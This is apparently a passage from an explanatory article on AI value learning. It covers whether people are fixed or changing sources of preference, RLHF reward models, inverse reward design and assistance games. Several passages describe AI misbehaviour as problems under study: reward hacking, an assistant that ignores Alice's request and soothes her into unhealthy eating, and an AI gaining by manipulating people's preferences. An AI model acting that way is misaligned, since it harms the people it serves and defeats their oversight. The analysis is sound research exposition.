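# Humans in AI Value Learning: Fixed Sources of Preference or Co-evolving Participants

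## What value learning is and what it assumes about people

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn what people want and act on it. The system infers this from what people do, how they rate its answers, and what they tell it. This is meant to address the worry that a machine does what its program specifies, which may poorly match what its makers intended. Nate Soares described the worry this way in "The value learning problem", a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group (abstract in MIRI's *New report*, 2015).

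"What people want" is ambiguous. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has listed several things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those shown by their choices), informed preferences, interests or well-being, and values. These often call for the same action when a person's wishes are stable, but they can conflict when those wishes change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. Following her latest instruction means ordering the food, though refusing is arguably in her interest. Her preferences could support either choice, depending on whether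 the assistant follows her earlier or later ones.

Most value learning methods treat the person as a fixed source of preferences. They assume that her preferences exist before the interaction and do not change, so the method only has to find out what they are. This assumption resolves Alice's case too quickly, but readers need some vocabulary to see where the methods make it.

### Reward functions, policies and θ

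A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or step, as a model of what a person wants. Suppose a salad scores 9 for health and 3 for pleasure, a burger scores 2 and 9, and Alice's reward for a meal is

$$R_\theta(\text{meal}) = \theta \times \text{health} + (1-\theta) \times \text{pleasure}.$$

The reward parameter θ determines Alice's reward function, here by setting how much health counts for her. At θ = 0.8 the salad is worth 7.8 and the burger 3.4. At θ = 0.2 the salad is worth 4.2 and the burger 7.6. The two meals tie at about 0.46, so an assistant that sees Alice order a salad learns only that her θ is above that value.

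Even this holds only if Alice orders what she prefers. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour, also assumes that the person acts effectively to get what she wants.

An assistant can consider several possible values of θ at once. An early proposal, quoted in the *value learning* entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, was to give the machine a pool of possible utility functions (roughly, reward functions) and assign each a probability based on the machine's history of interaction. The machine then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. If the assistant considers θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.2 equally likely, the salad averages 6.0 and the burger 5.5, so it should suggest the salad until it learns more.

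A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. In the standard set-up, designers look for the policy π that makes the expected total reward, V(π), as large as possible:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1} \mid \pi\,\right], \qquad \text{where } r_t = R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step t, $a_t$ is what the AI does in it, $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation, and $r_t$ is the reward for that step. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance outcomes when the AI follows π. H is the planning horizon, the number of steps included in the sum, so a horizon of one meal leaves out next year's blood test.

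The θ in this formula has no time index, so the formula represents Alice as a fixed source of preferences. If her reward parameter changes over time, it becomes θ<sub>t</sub>, and someone has to decide which version of her preferences to use when scoring each meal. To make that decision explicit, Carroll and colleagues built a dynamic-reward model, in which the AI's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the world.

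In practice, nobody writes R by hand for a chatbot. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) arguably the most common approach to alignment. In RLHF, the reward function comes from people who compare alternative answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, until the preferred ones tend to score higher. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the chatbot's policy towards answers that score well.

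The people who compared the answers may have done so in a single sitting. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) objects that such data give only a snapshot, and that a model trained on them may fail to predict the same person's later decisions. The data are also narrow. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that raters usually judge something like how well a response follows an instruction. Such judgements leave open what would be good for the rater over a year. They still think it reasonable to treat preferences as static when people use a system over short periods and the wider social setting can be ignored. These conditions probably hold for a single grocery order, but probably not for an assistant that remembers a user for months.

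### Beliefs, wants, preferences and values

Alice's second request shows that something about her has changed, but the change may be in a belief. Suppose she has heard that the restaurant has a new recipe, and now thinks the burger deserves 8 for health instead of 2. With θ still at 0.8, the burger is worth 8.2 to her and beats the salad. An assistant that keeps the old health score will conclude that her θ has fallen below 0.46. It will report that her preferences have changed, although she cares about her health exactly as much as before.

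It could also be a momentary want, such as hunger at the end of a long day. Or she may have changed her preference, meaning how she ranks the options. The deepest change would be in her values, the general standards behind her rankings. For example, health might now matter less to her relative to company or enjoyment. The right response differs in each case. If she has a false belief, the assistant should correct it. If she has a momentary want, it might wait half an hour. If she has a settled new preference, it has reason to order the food, and if her values have changed, it has reason to reconsider the whole diet plan.

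McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found values, goals and preferences used interchangeably as the thing to align with. They propose to reserve "values" for the most abstract level, "goals" for what those values call for in a particular context, and "preferences" for priorities among options. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, instead distinguish short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity (the commitments that go with being a certain kind of person) and values, and stress that these coexist and can conflict. On this view, Alice can sincerely crave the burger and, at the same time, sincerely think of herself as someone who looks after her health.

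Behaviour can therefore change while values stay the same. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) gives the example of an employee who values honesty but follows a manager's instruction to withhold some information from a client during a negotiation. An assistant that inferred the employee's values from this would get them wrong. Values are also hard to measure because stated preferences can change with the wording of a description even when values do not. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when the description gave survival rates than when it gave the equivalent death rates.

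Existing methods mostly cannot tell these cases apart, so Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly, as a person's whole "cognitive state", meaning everything in her that affects how she evaluates an action, including beliefs and emotions. Methods that learn rewards from behaviour pick up all of it. They may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count getting full or correcting a belief as a change of reward function, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate out such changes. A reported shift in θ may therefore be a shift in appetite, and how far a claim that preferences changed can be trusted depends on how carefully someone ruled out the alternatives.

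### Three questions about the person

Writers who object to treating people as fixed sources of preference often do so for different reasons. Some argue that people take an active part in value learning, some that people change, and some that machines change people. Each objection matters for what Alice's assistant should do.

**Does the person act as a partner, or only as a source of data?** If Alice is only a source of data, her two requests are conflicting evidence about what she wants. The assistant weighs them, perhaps giving more weight to the recent one, and may well order the food. This approach can still be careful. Inverse reward design, for instance, treats even a written-out reward function only as evidence of what its designer meant.

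Now suppose Alice is an active partner, someone who chooses what she does partly to inform or steer the AI. She made the first request because she expected the second, and she meant it to tell the assistant how to interpret the fast-food order, so the order alone doesn't override it. The assistant should refuse the order, or at least ask whether this is the lapse she warned of. Assistance games, in which a person and an AI share one reward function that only the person knows, formalize this idea. McKinlay and colleagues also describe people as active participants and not just sources of information, though they mainly mean that people have a say in how systems are designed.

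θ may be fixed and known to Alice. If so, one of her requests misrepresents her preferences, and she has already indicated that it is the fast-food order. That order is then a slip, and the assistant should refuse it.

Alice may instead have a fixed θ that she is still discovering. She could not know how much she would miss burgers until she had gone a month without them. Her later request draws on more experience than her earlier one, so the assistant should lean towards it. It would also have been better for the assistant to help her try things out before locking in a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe models of this sort, in which a person has true preferences that she does not know at first but that the AI can still aim at. They contrast this with genuine value change, where the later preferences differ from the earlier ones but are no better informed.

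Preference drift is a change in θ that would happen whatever the AI did. Alice gets older, or makes friends who like eating out, and her θ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Neither the rule she made earlier nor the request she makes now, when she is hungry, is a mistake. The assistant has to choose which to follow, and more data about her can't settle that choice. Better data can only keep its estimate of θ up to date, so it has a reason to ask her about the diet from time to time.

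Lastly, θ may respond to the AI. Carroll and colleagues use "influence" to mean a change in the course of θ compared with what would have happened had the AI done nothing. In their second version of the story, the designers trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging good habits, so it ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly content. Her order for fast food is poor evidence that the assistant should fill it, since the assistant helped bring the order about. The assistant ought to stop soothing her, tell her plainly what is known about her health, and give more weight to what she wanted before the soothing began. Influence alone is not proof of wrongdoing, however, since an assistant that taught her accurate facts about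 nutrition might also change the course of θ.

All four stories produce the same two requests. An assistant that sees only the requests cannot infer which story applies, so what it learns depends heavily on the model chosen before learning starts.

Whether a person teaches an assistant is independent of whether her preferences change. Someone who has always hated coriander, and says so on the first day so that the assistant never suggests it, is teaching deliberately with a fixed preference. In a case from McKinlay and colleagues, a social media user wants entertainment at first, and later wants to protect her mental health by clicking less carelessly. If she tells the platform nothing, her θ has changed without any deliberate teaching. Alice could be doing both, or neither. Making the person a partner therefore does not solve the problem of changing preferences, and a model in which θ changes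 may still treat her as something to observe.

An AI's model of a person can feed back into the person through a loop. An assistant's estimate of Alice shapes what it does, its behaviour shapes Alice, and her behaviour then updates the estimate. When her preferences and the AI's model each change in response to the other, the two co-evolve. Influence without this loop isn't feedback. For example, a burger poster that every customer sees can change Alice's appetite although nobody has modelled her.

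Tomašev and colleagues simulated such a loop. In each round, the AI's model of the user moves part of the way towards the user's present values, and the user's values move part of the way towards the model. The simulated users also respond to their friends, their surroundings and chance. For a simpler example without those other influences, suppose that Alice has drifted to θ = 0.4 while the assistant's estimate is still 0.8, and that each closes a quarter of the gap per round. After one round Alice is at 0.5 and the estimate is at 0.7. After two they are at 0.55 and 0.65, and they eventually meet at 0.6. Alice preferred the burger at 0.4, but from the first round on she prefers the salad again, so the assistant's out-of-date estimate looks as if it had been right all along. The simulation assumes that the model pulls on the user, and the size of the pull in this example is invented, so the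 numbers show how a loop could work but don't measure how strong it is in real life.

If Alice's orders closely match the assistant's estimate of what she wants, and its suggestions don't influence those orders, the assistant can take the match as a sign that the estimate is correct and keep tailoring its suggestions to it. When its suggestions do influence what she orders, the match is much weaker evidence, because the assistant has helped shape both her orders and the estimate. It then has reason to show her meals that the estimate would have left out, and to ask her again whether she still wants the diet.

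## The person as a fixed source: preference inference and inverse reward design

The usual way to learn from Alice's orders is to assume that no such feedback occurs and to treat every order as evidence about one fixed θ. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first stating the problem formally, in 2000.

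To work backwards from behavior to θ, a method needs a forward model, a rule for what someone with a given θ would do. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) notes that designers of interactive systems commonly assume people are rational, with some allowance for randomness.

### From choices to preferences

The allowance matters. If the assistant assumed that Alice always orders the better meal, one salad would tell it that her θ is above 0.46 and one burger that it is below, which leaves only the tie. Most methods therefore use the noisily rational choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It makes better options more likely without making them certain:

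$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R_\theta(c'))}$$

Here C is the set of options, c is the one the person picks, and β is the rationality parameter. The person picks at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always picking the best option as β grows. With θ at 0.8, the salad is worth 7.8 to Alice and the burger 3.4, so she orders the salad about 99% of the time if β is 1 and about 61% of the time if β is 0.1.

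The exponential form has some justification. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive it for a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option. It is the distribution that assumes the least about her beyond that constraint, and a wider margin means a lower β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that other kinds of noise are just as plausible. Marketing researchers often assume instead that people maximise a randomly perturbed utility.

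Bayes' rule then turns the choice rule around:

$$P(\theta \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(c \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

How much the assistant can infer from a single order depends on the β it assumes. Suppose it considers θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.2 equally likely, and Alice orders a salad. With β at 1, she would do this 99% of the time if θ were 0.8 and 3% of the time if θ were 0.2, so the probability that θ is 0.8 rises from 50% to 97%. With β at 0.1, she would order the salad 61% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second, so the probability rises only to 59%.

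For a series of choices, the method multiplies the likelihoods:

$$P(\theta \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid \theta)$$

The same θ appears in every factor, so the formula models the person as a fixed source. Even choices made months apart are treated as repeated readings of one quantity.

Jeon and colleagues show that a similar product covers much more than orders. Demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off can count as noisily rational choices, as long as the designer specifies what the person was choosing between and what each option means for the robot. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have done nothing is in effect choosing for it to stand still rather than carry on, so the robot learns that its plan was worse than standing still. In their tests, demonstrations were most informative at the start,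 when the robot had little information, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

When there are only two options, A and B, the rule reduces to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\right)}$$

which is the form behind the reward models used in RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives its older statistical name, the Bradley–Terry model. In a chatbot's reward model, r is a neural network, and keeping a probability for every possible setting of the network is impractical. Developers instead look for the one setting that makes the raters' recorded choices most probable. With β set to 1, this means minimising

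$$-\sum \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})]\right)}$$

over all the comparisons. If the network scores the preferred answer at 2 and the rejected one at 1, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%. Training pushes the scores apart where raters agree, and holds them close together where raters split. Only differences count, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Neither does doubling every score and halving β, which means that the data cannot tell strong preferences expressed carelessly from weak preferences expressed carefully.

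According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice uses one constant β for all feedback. The paper proposes adjusting β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, in theory and in experiments, that setting β too high is especially harmful, because a robot that overestimates how carefully a person chooses treats her mistakes as evidence of what she wants. It also found that a β estimated from data can roughly account for many systematic biases.

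I'd expect that to have limits, because noise cancels over many choices and a bias does not.

Suppose Alice orders a burger whenever the menu opens with a photograph of one. Each of these orders makes the assistant more confident in a θ she doesn't have. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if a choice rule can't explain what people do when their reward is known, it can't be used to infer an unknown reward. Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of human rationality is false, citing work that Kahneman, Tversky and others began in the 1970s. How much this matters depends on how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the choice rule. Skalse and Abate report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong choice rule led to large errors, though the errors shrank as the rule improved.

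### When the designer writes the reward down

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a written reward function is only more evidence of what its designer wants, which still has to be inferred. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and expects the terrain to be grass and dirt paths. She rewards reaching the gold and penalises grass, but never thinks about lava. When the robot later meets lava, it drives in because the reward function has no penalty for it.

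Inverse reward design asks what she probably meant, given what she wrote and where she expected the robot to work. Call the written reward parameter $\tilde\theta$, the intended one θ\*, and the environment she had in mind $\tilde M$. A path ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and its reward is the weighted sum θ<sup>⊤</sup>φ(ξ). The likelihood of what she wrote is

$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

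Suppose a robot follows the written reward in $\tilde M$. The higher its paths score under the intended reward, the more likely the designer was to write that reward function. This is the noisily rational choice rule again, with the reward functions she might have written as the options.

Let $\tilde\phi(\tilde\theta)$ stand for the average features of those paths. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

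$$P(\theta^* = \theta \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\theta^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde\theta)\right)}{\tilde Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta), \qquad \tilde Z(\theta) = \int \exp\left(\beta\,\theta^\top \tilde\phi(\theta')\right) d\theta'$$

The term $\tilde Z(\theta)$ adds up how well each reward function the designer could have written would have done when scored by θ. Without it, a θ that assigns high reward to every path would look like a good explanation of any reward function she wrote.

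No path in $\tilde M$ crosses lava, so the lava feature is always zero and its weight drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$. The written reward therefore gives the robot no new information about the designer's view of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally treats the missing penalty as evidence that lava is harmless. The reward does give the robot information about grass, because a different view of grass would have led to different paths in the environment the designer had in mind.

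Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in one of two ways. They either sample a limited number of alternative reward functions, or work out how the robot would behave in $\tilde M$ under the written reward and treat that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, with a higher β representing more trust in the designer.

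### Risk-averse planning and the Lavaland experiment

Uncertainty about lava protects the robot only if it affects the plan, and averaging over the possible rewards doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the gold is worth 10, a shortcut crosses three lava squares, and a detour costs 4. If lava is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5 per square, the shortcut is worth either 25 or −5, which averages 10. The detour is worth 6 in either case, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava.

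Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a set of possible reward parameters from the posterior and choose the path whose worst case is best:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{\theta \in \{\theta_i\}} \theta^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The worst case is −5 for the shortcut and 6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. In trials, taking the worst case separately at each step was safer, because a single sampled θ then doesn't have to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once. Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome is given a reward of zero, which makes no difference to a robot that maximises average reward. The best results came from giving the average features from training a reward of zero, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to that in training.

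"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The paper measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared robots using inverse reward design with robots that took the written reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but the designer wrote the reward without lava in mind. Another version modelled reward hacking, in which a system scores well by the written reward while missing its purpose. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The written reward therefore gave no basis for favouring either sensor, and the cautious robot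 headed for the square that both registered as the target. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in both versions.

The harder versions had no lava indicator. For each square, the robot saw 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer's reward was a linear fit to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, with target worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. The robot still mostly avoided lava, much as it had in the simple versions. In the other version, a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, and the reward depended on that label. All the methods did worse here because the classifier could label a lava square as the target before any reasoning about rewards began.

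These results are encouraging, but the problem was small and no human designer took part. In the simple versions, the experimenters drew the written rewards at random. The method also assumes that a designer's errors are independent noise, while a real designer might overlook the same kind of thing every time. And because the robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar, it would avoid an unexpected second pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the posterior will be more useful for deciding when the robot should ask the designer a question.

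Later methods pursue the same goal in other ways. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a written reward and uses people's comparisons to correct it where it scores steps too high. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of written rewards that are plausible proxies for the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as a random variable, but the randomness represents the AI's ignorance of the designer's preferences, not changes in them.

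Inverse reward design also assumes a single fixed intention, though it allows for a designer who misstates it. Suppose she penalises grass in March and removes the penalty in June because she no longer cares about the lawn. Since the method uses a single θ\* for both versions, the robot has to treat them as imperfect statements of the same intention.

### Ten healthy meals, then ten fast-food meals

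A small calculation shows what happens when the wish does change. Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses about Alice. Under the first, a healthy meal has utility 1 and fast food has utility 0, and the second reverses these values. The assistant starts with equal priors and sets β to 1, so under each hypothesis Alice orders the meal with the higher utility with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and the other meal with probability 27%. Each order therefore multiplies the odds of the hypothesis it fits by e.

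After ten healthy meals, the odds for the health hypothesis are e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000 to 1, and its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995.$$

Then Alice orders ten fast-food meals. Each one divides the odds by e, so after the tenth they are back to 1, and the fixed model ends at 50:50, where it began. It would end there too if she had alternated between the two kinds of meal for twenty days, or had never ordered anything. The model can represent a change of mind only as new evidence cancelling earlier evidence.

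If the assistant also estimates β, the value that best fits ten orders of each kind is β = 0. The assistant would then conclude that Alice picks her meals at random, although she was perfectly consistent in each period.

If each period has its own θ, with equal priors at the start of both, the first ten meals give the health hypothesis a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−10</sup>) for the first period, and the last ten give the fast-food hypothesis the same probability for the second. The assistant is almost certain of both. It gives fast food a 73% probability at the next meal, whereas the fixed model gives each option 50%.

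This sequence of orders is about 5,500 times as probable under the two-period model as under the fixed model. If the assistant doesn't know when the change came and spreads its prior evenly over the 19 possible dates, the sequence is still at least 290 times as probable. So the data contain evidence of a change, but an assistant can find it only if its designers allowed for one.

### Reasons to keep θ fixed

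One advantage of this assumption is that evidence can accumulate across choices, which requires something to stay the same between them. In the same calculation, if Alice had eaten twenty healthy meals, the fixed model would have reached odds of e<sup>20</sup>, nearly 500 million to 1. If instead she could have an unrelated θ at every meal, each order would support a conclusion about that meal only, with 73% confidence, and twenty orders would leave the prediction for the next one at 50:50.

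A fixed θ also gives the AI a well-defined target. Any two policies can be ranked by the total reward they would earn under the same reward function, and if the AI misjudges that function, its error has a definite size. Carroll and colleagues show that when θ changes, even a complete description of how it changes may not determine which policy is best.

The argument for fixed preferences that matters most for safety is that if what Alice wants is settled before the assistant acts, the assistant can't improve its score by talking her into wanting something easier. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises this argument by considering an AI that can take over a person's behaviour, by means that range from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. If the person's reward function stays the same, her new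 behaviour scores badly by it, and the manipulation shows up as high regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable score. If the reward function may change along with the behaviour, she counts as a rational person pursuing her new preferences, so regret no longer reveals the manipulation.

This protection is weaker than it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that real people often fail to do what is best by their own reward function, so an AI that serves a fixed θ gains by taking control, if only to make the person pursue her own goals more efficiently. An assistant that holds Alice to θ = 0.8 cannot count her contentment with burgers as a success, but it could score very well by making burgers disgust her. Carroll and colleagues also argue that serving a person's initial wants can still leave an AI with an incentive to influence her later ones. A fixed target can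 also lock people in to preferences they would have revised, and it fits poorly with people who are still discovering what they like. It does, however, prevent the AI from counting a changed preference as a success merely because the new preference is easier to satisfy.

### Preferences and irrationality look the same from outside

All these advantages depend on being able to find θ. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone is not enough to do this, even when θ never changes.

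"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. An observer can therefore reconcile a person's behaviour with any reward function by assuming a suitable set of biases and mistakes.

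More data about people's behaviour would not solve the problem. Ho and Griffiths describe a neural network, trained on choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, that predicted people's choices better than every existing psychological theory. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. If two explanations make the same predictions, no evidence can change their relative probability, as the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. The AI can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that the behaviour has not ruled out.

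Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. The surprising part of the paper is that this fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some absurd explanations are then about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
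- She wants whatever she does. The reward is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of whatever she does, and always picks the worst option.

An implausible explanation of a person's behaviour can take little more than a description of that behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation needs much more. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer, but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. They do prove that reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore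 can't be used to distinguish someone who values her health and looks after it well from someone who wants to ruin her health but plans so badly that she protects it.

A less contrived example of theirs is a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. An observer who knew how she reached the decision could tell the cases apart. Watching her play when she knows his cards could also work, but only if the observer already assumes a good deal about how people pursue what they want.

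People often agree when they make such judgements about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this is because people share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people plausibly want and what counts as acting sensibly, which nobody can derive from behaviour alone. The noisily rational choice rule is one such assumption, namely that the person tends to choose what she wants. With a fixed θ, that assumption was enough to make the assistant almost certain after ten healthy meals.

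If Alice's preferences, θ, can change freely, assuming that she is rational is no longer enough to tell her preferences from her mistakes. Suppose she orders a salad on Monday and a burger on Tuesday. If she has one fixed ranking of meals, she can't have preferred what she ordered both times, so at least one order was a mistake. If θ can differ each day, the assistant can conclude that she always wants whatever she orders, and then nothing she does can count as a mistake. The assistant also needs an assumption about how often and why preferences change, which it can't infer from her orders alone.

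Limiting Alice to a single change still leaves an ambiguity. The two-period model gave a probability of almost 1 that she had come to prefer fast food, but only because it fixed β at 1, which assumes she was still choosing what she wanted. Suppose that in the second period she was exhausted and kept choosing against her own preferences, which corresponds to β = −1. Given the same ten fast-food meals, the probability that she still preferred healthy food would then be the same 1/(1 + e<sup>−10</sup>).

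## The person as an active partner with fixed preferences

Alice could settle that question by telling the assistant that she is exhausted and that it should ignore her orders this week. Inverse reinforcement learning can make little use of such a remark, because it assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a model without that assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her some, not to want coffee itself. The robot would also learn poorly from watching her make it efficiently, because she would never stop to show where she keeps the spare coffee or explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The model shares the paper's name, but later papers mostly call it an assistance game.

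### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a person H and a robot R:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

S is the set of situations, and A<sup>H</sup> and A<sup>R</sup> are the actions open to each player. T gives the probability of each next situation, given the present one and both actions. Θ is the set of reward parameters the person might have, and R (in the tuple) is the reward function those parameters determine. P<sub>0</sub> is the probability of each starting situation and θ, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.

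Chance first draws a starting situation and a θ. The person sees θ and the robot does not, although both know P<sub>0</sub>. At each step both see the situation, choose their actions, observe what the other did, and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The situation and the actions have a time index, but θ doesn't. The 2016 definition describes Θ as "a set of possible static reward parameters", and θ is drawn at random once, before play begins. The person can teach, correct and answer questions, but her preferences stay the same throughout.

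Because the robot's score depends on the person's θ, the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by revealing it. Nobody has to program teaching or asking as separate goals. In Alice's menu example, the assistant thought θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.2 equally likely, and its best guess was the salad, with an average reward of 6.0. If it asks first and she answers truthfully, it serves either a salad with a reward of 7.8 or a burger with a reward of 7.6, for an average of 7.7. Asking raises the average reward by 1.7, so the assistant should ask unless the interruption would reduce her reward by more than that.

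### Why teaching can beat demonstrating

A person who does what is best for herself, as if she were alone, may teach a robot poorly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a game about making office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

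Suppose her θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. Acting as if alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1 from her own work, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 from her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. The same comparison favours one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

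For larger problems they approximated the best lesson. In the features notation from inverse reward design, the person picks the path τ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2,$$

where φ<sub>θ</sub> is the average set of features that the robot would expect from someone with her θ, and η sets how much she cares about being understood. The first term rewards a good path, while the second penalises a misleading one.

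They tested this on a grid with several areas of different reward. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then acted alone on what it had inferred. The demonstrator who behaved as if alone went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The teaching demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching gave the robot a significantly better estimate of θ and a better policy. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the person as moderately rational. A robot that models her behaviour as random learns nothing from her path. If it models her as perfectly rational, many values of θ predict the same path, so she cannot signal the difference between them.

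An algorithm played the person, so the experiment shows what a good teacher would gain but not whether people teach this way. Solving the game was also slow, because a plan had to specify what the person would do under every possible θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) consider a person and a robot cooking together, where each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, the older method has to evaluate 4² × 4 = 64 joint options at each step, and with ten recipes it has to evaluate over 4 million. Malik and colleagues work out the person's best response directly from the robot's plan, which leaves only the robot's 4 actions to evaluate. Their method also allows for a noisily rational person. In the solutions, the person sometimes picks an action that is worse for the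 meal because it signals more clearly which meal she wants.

### Interpreting an action as a signal

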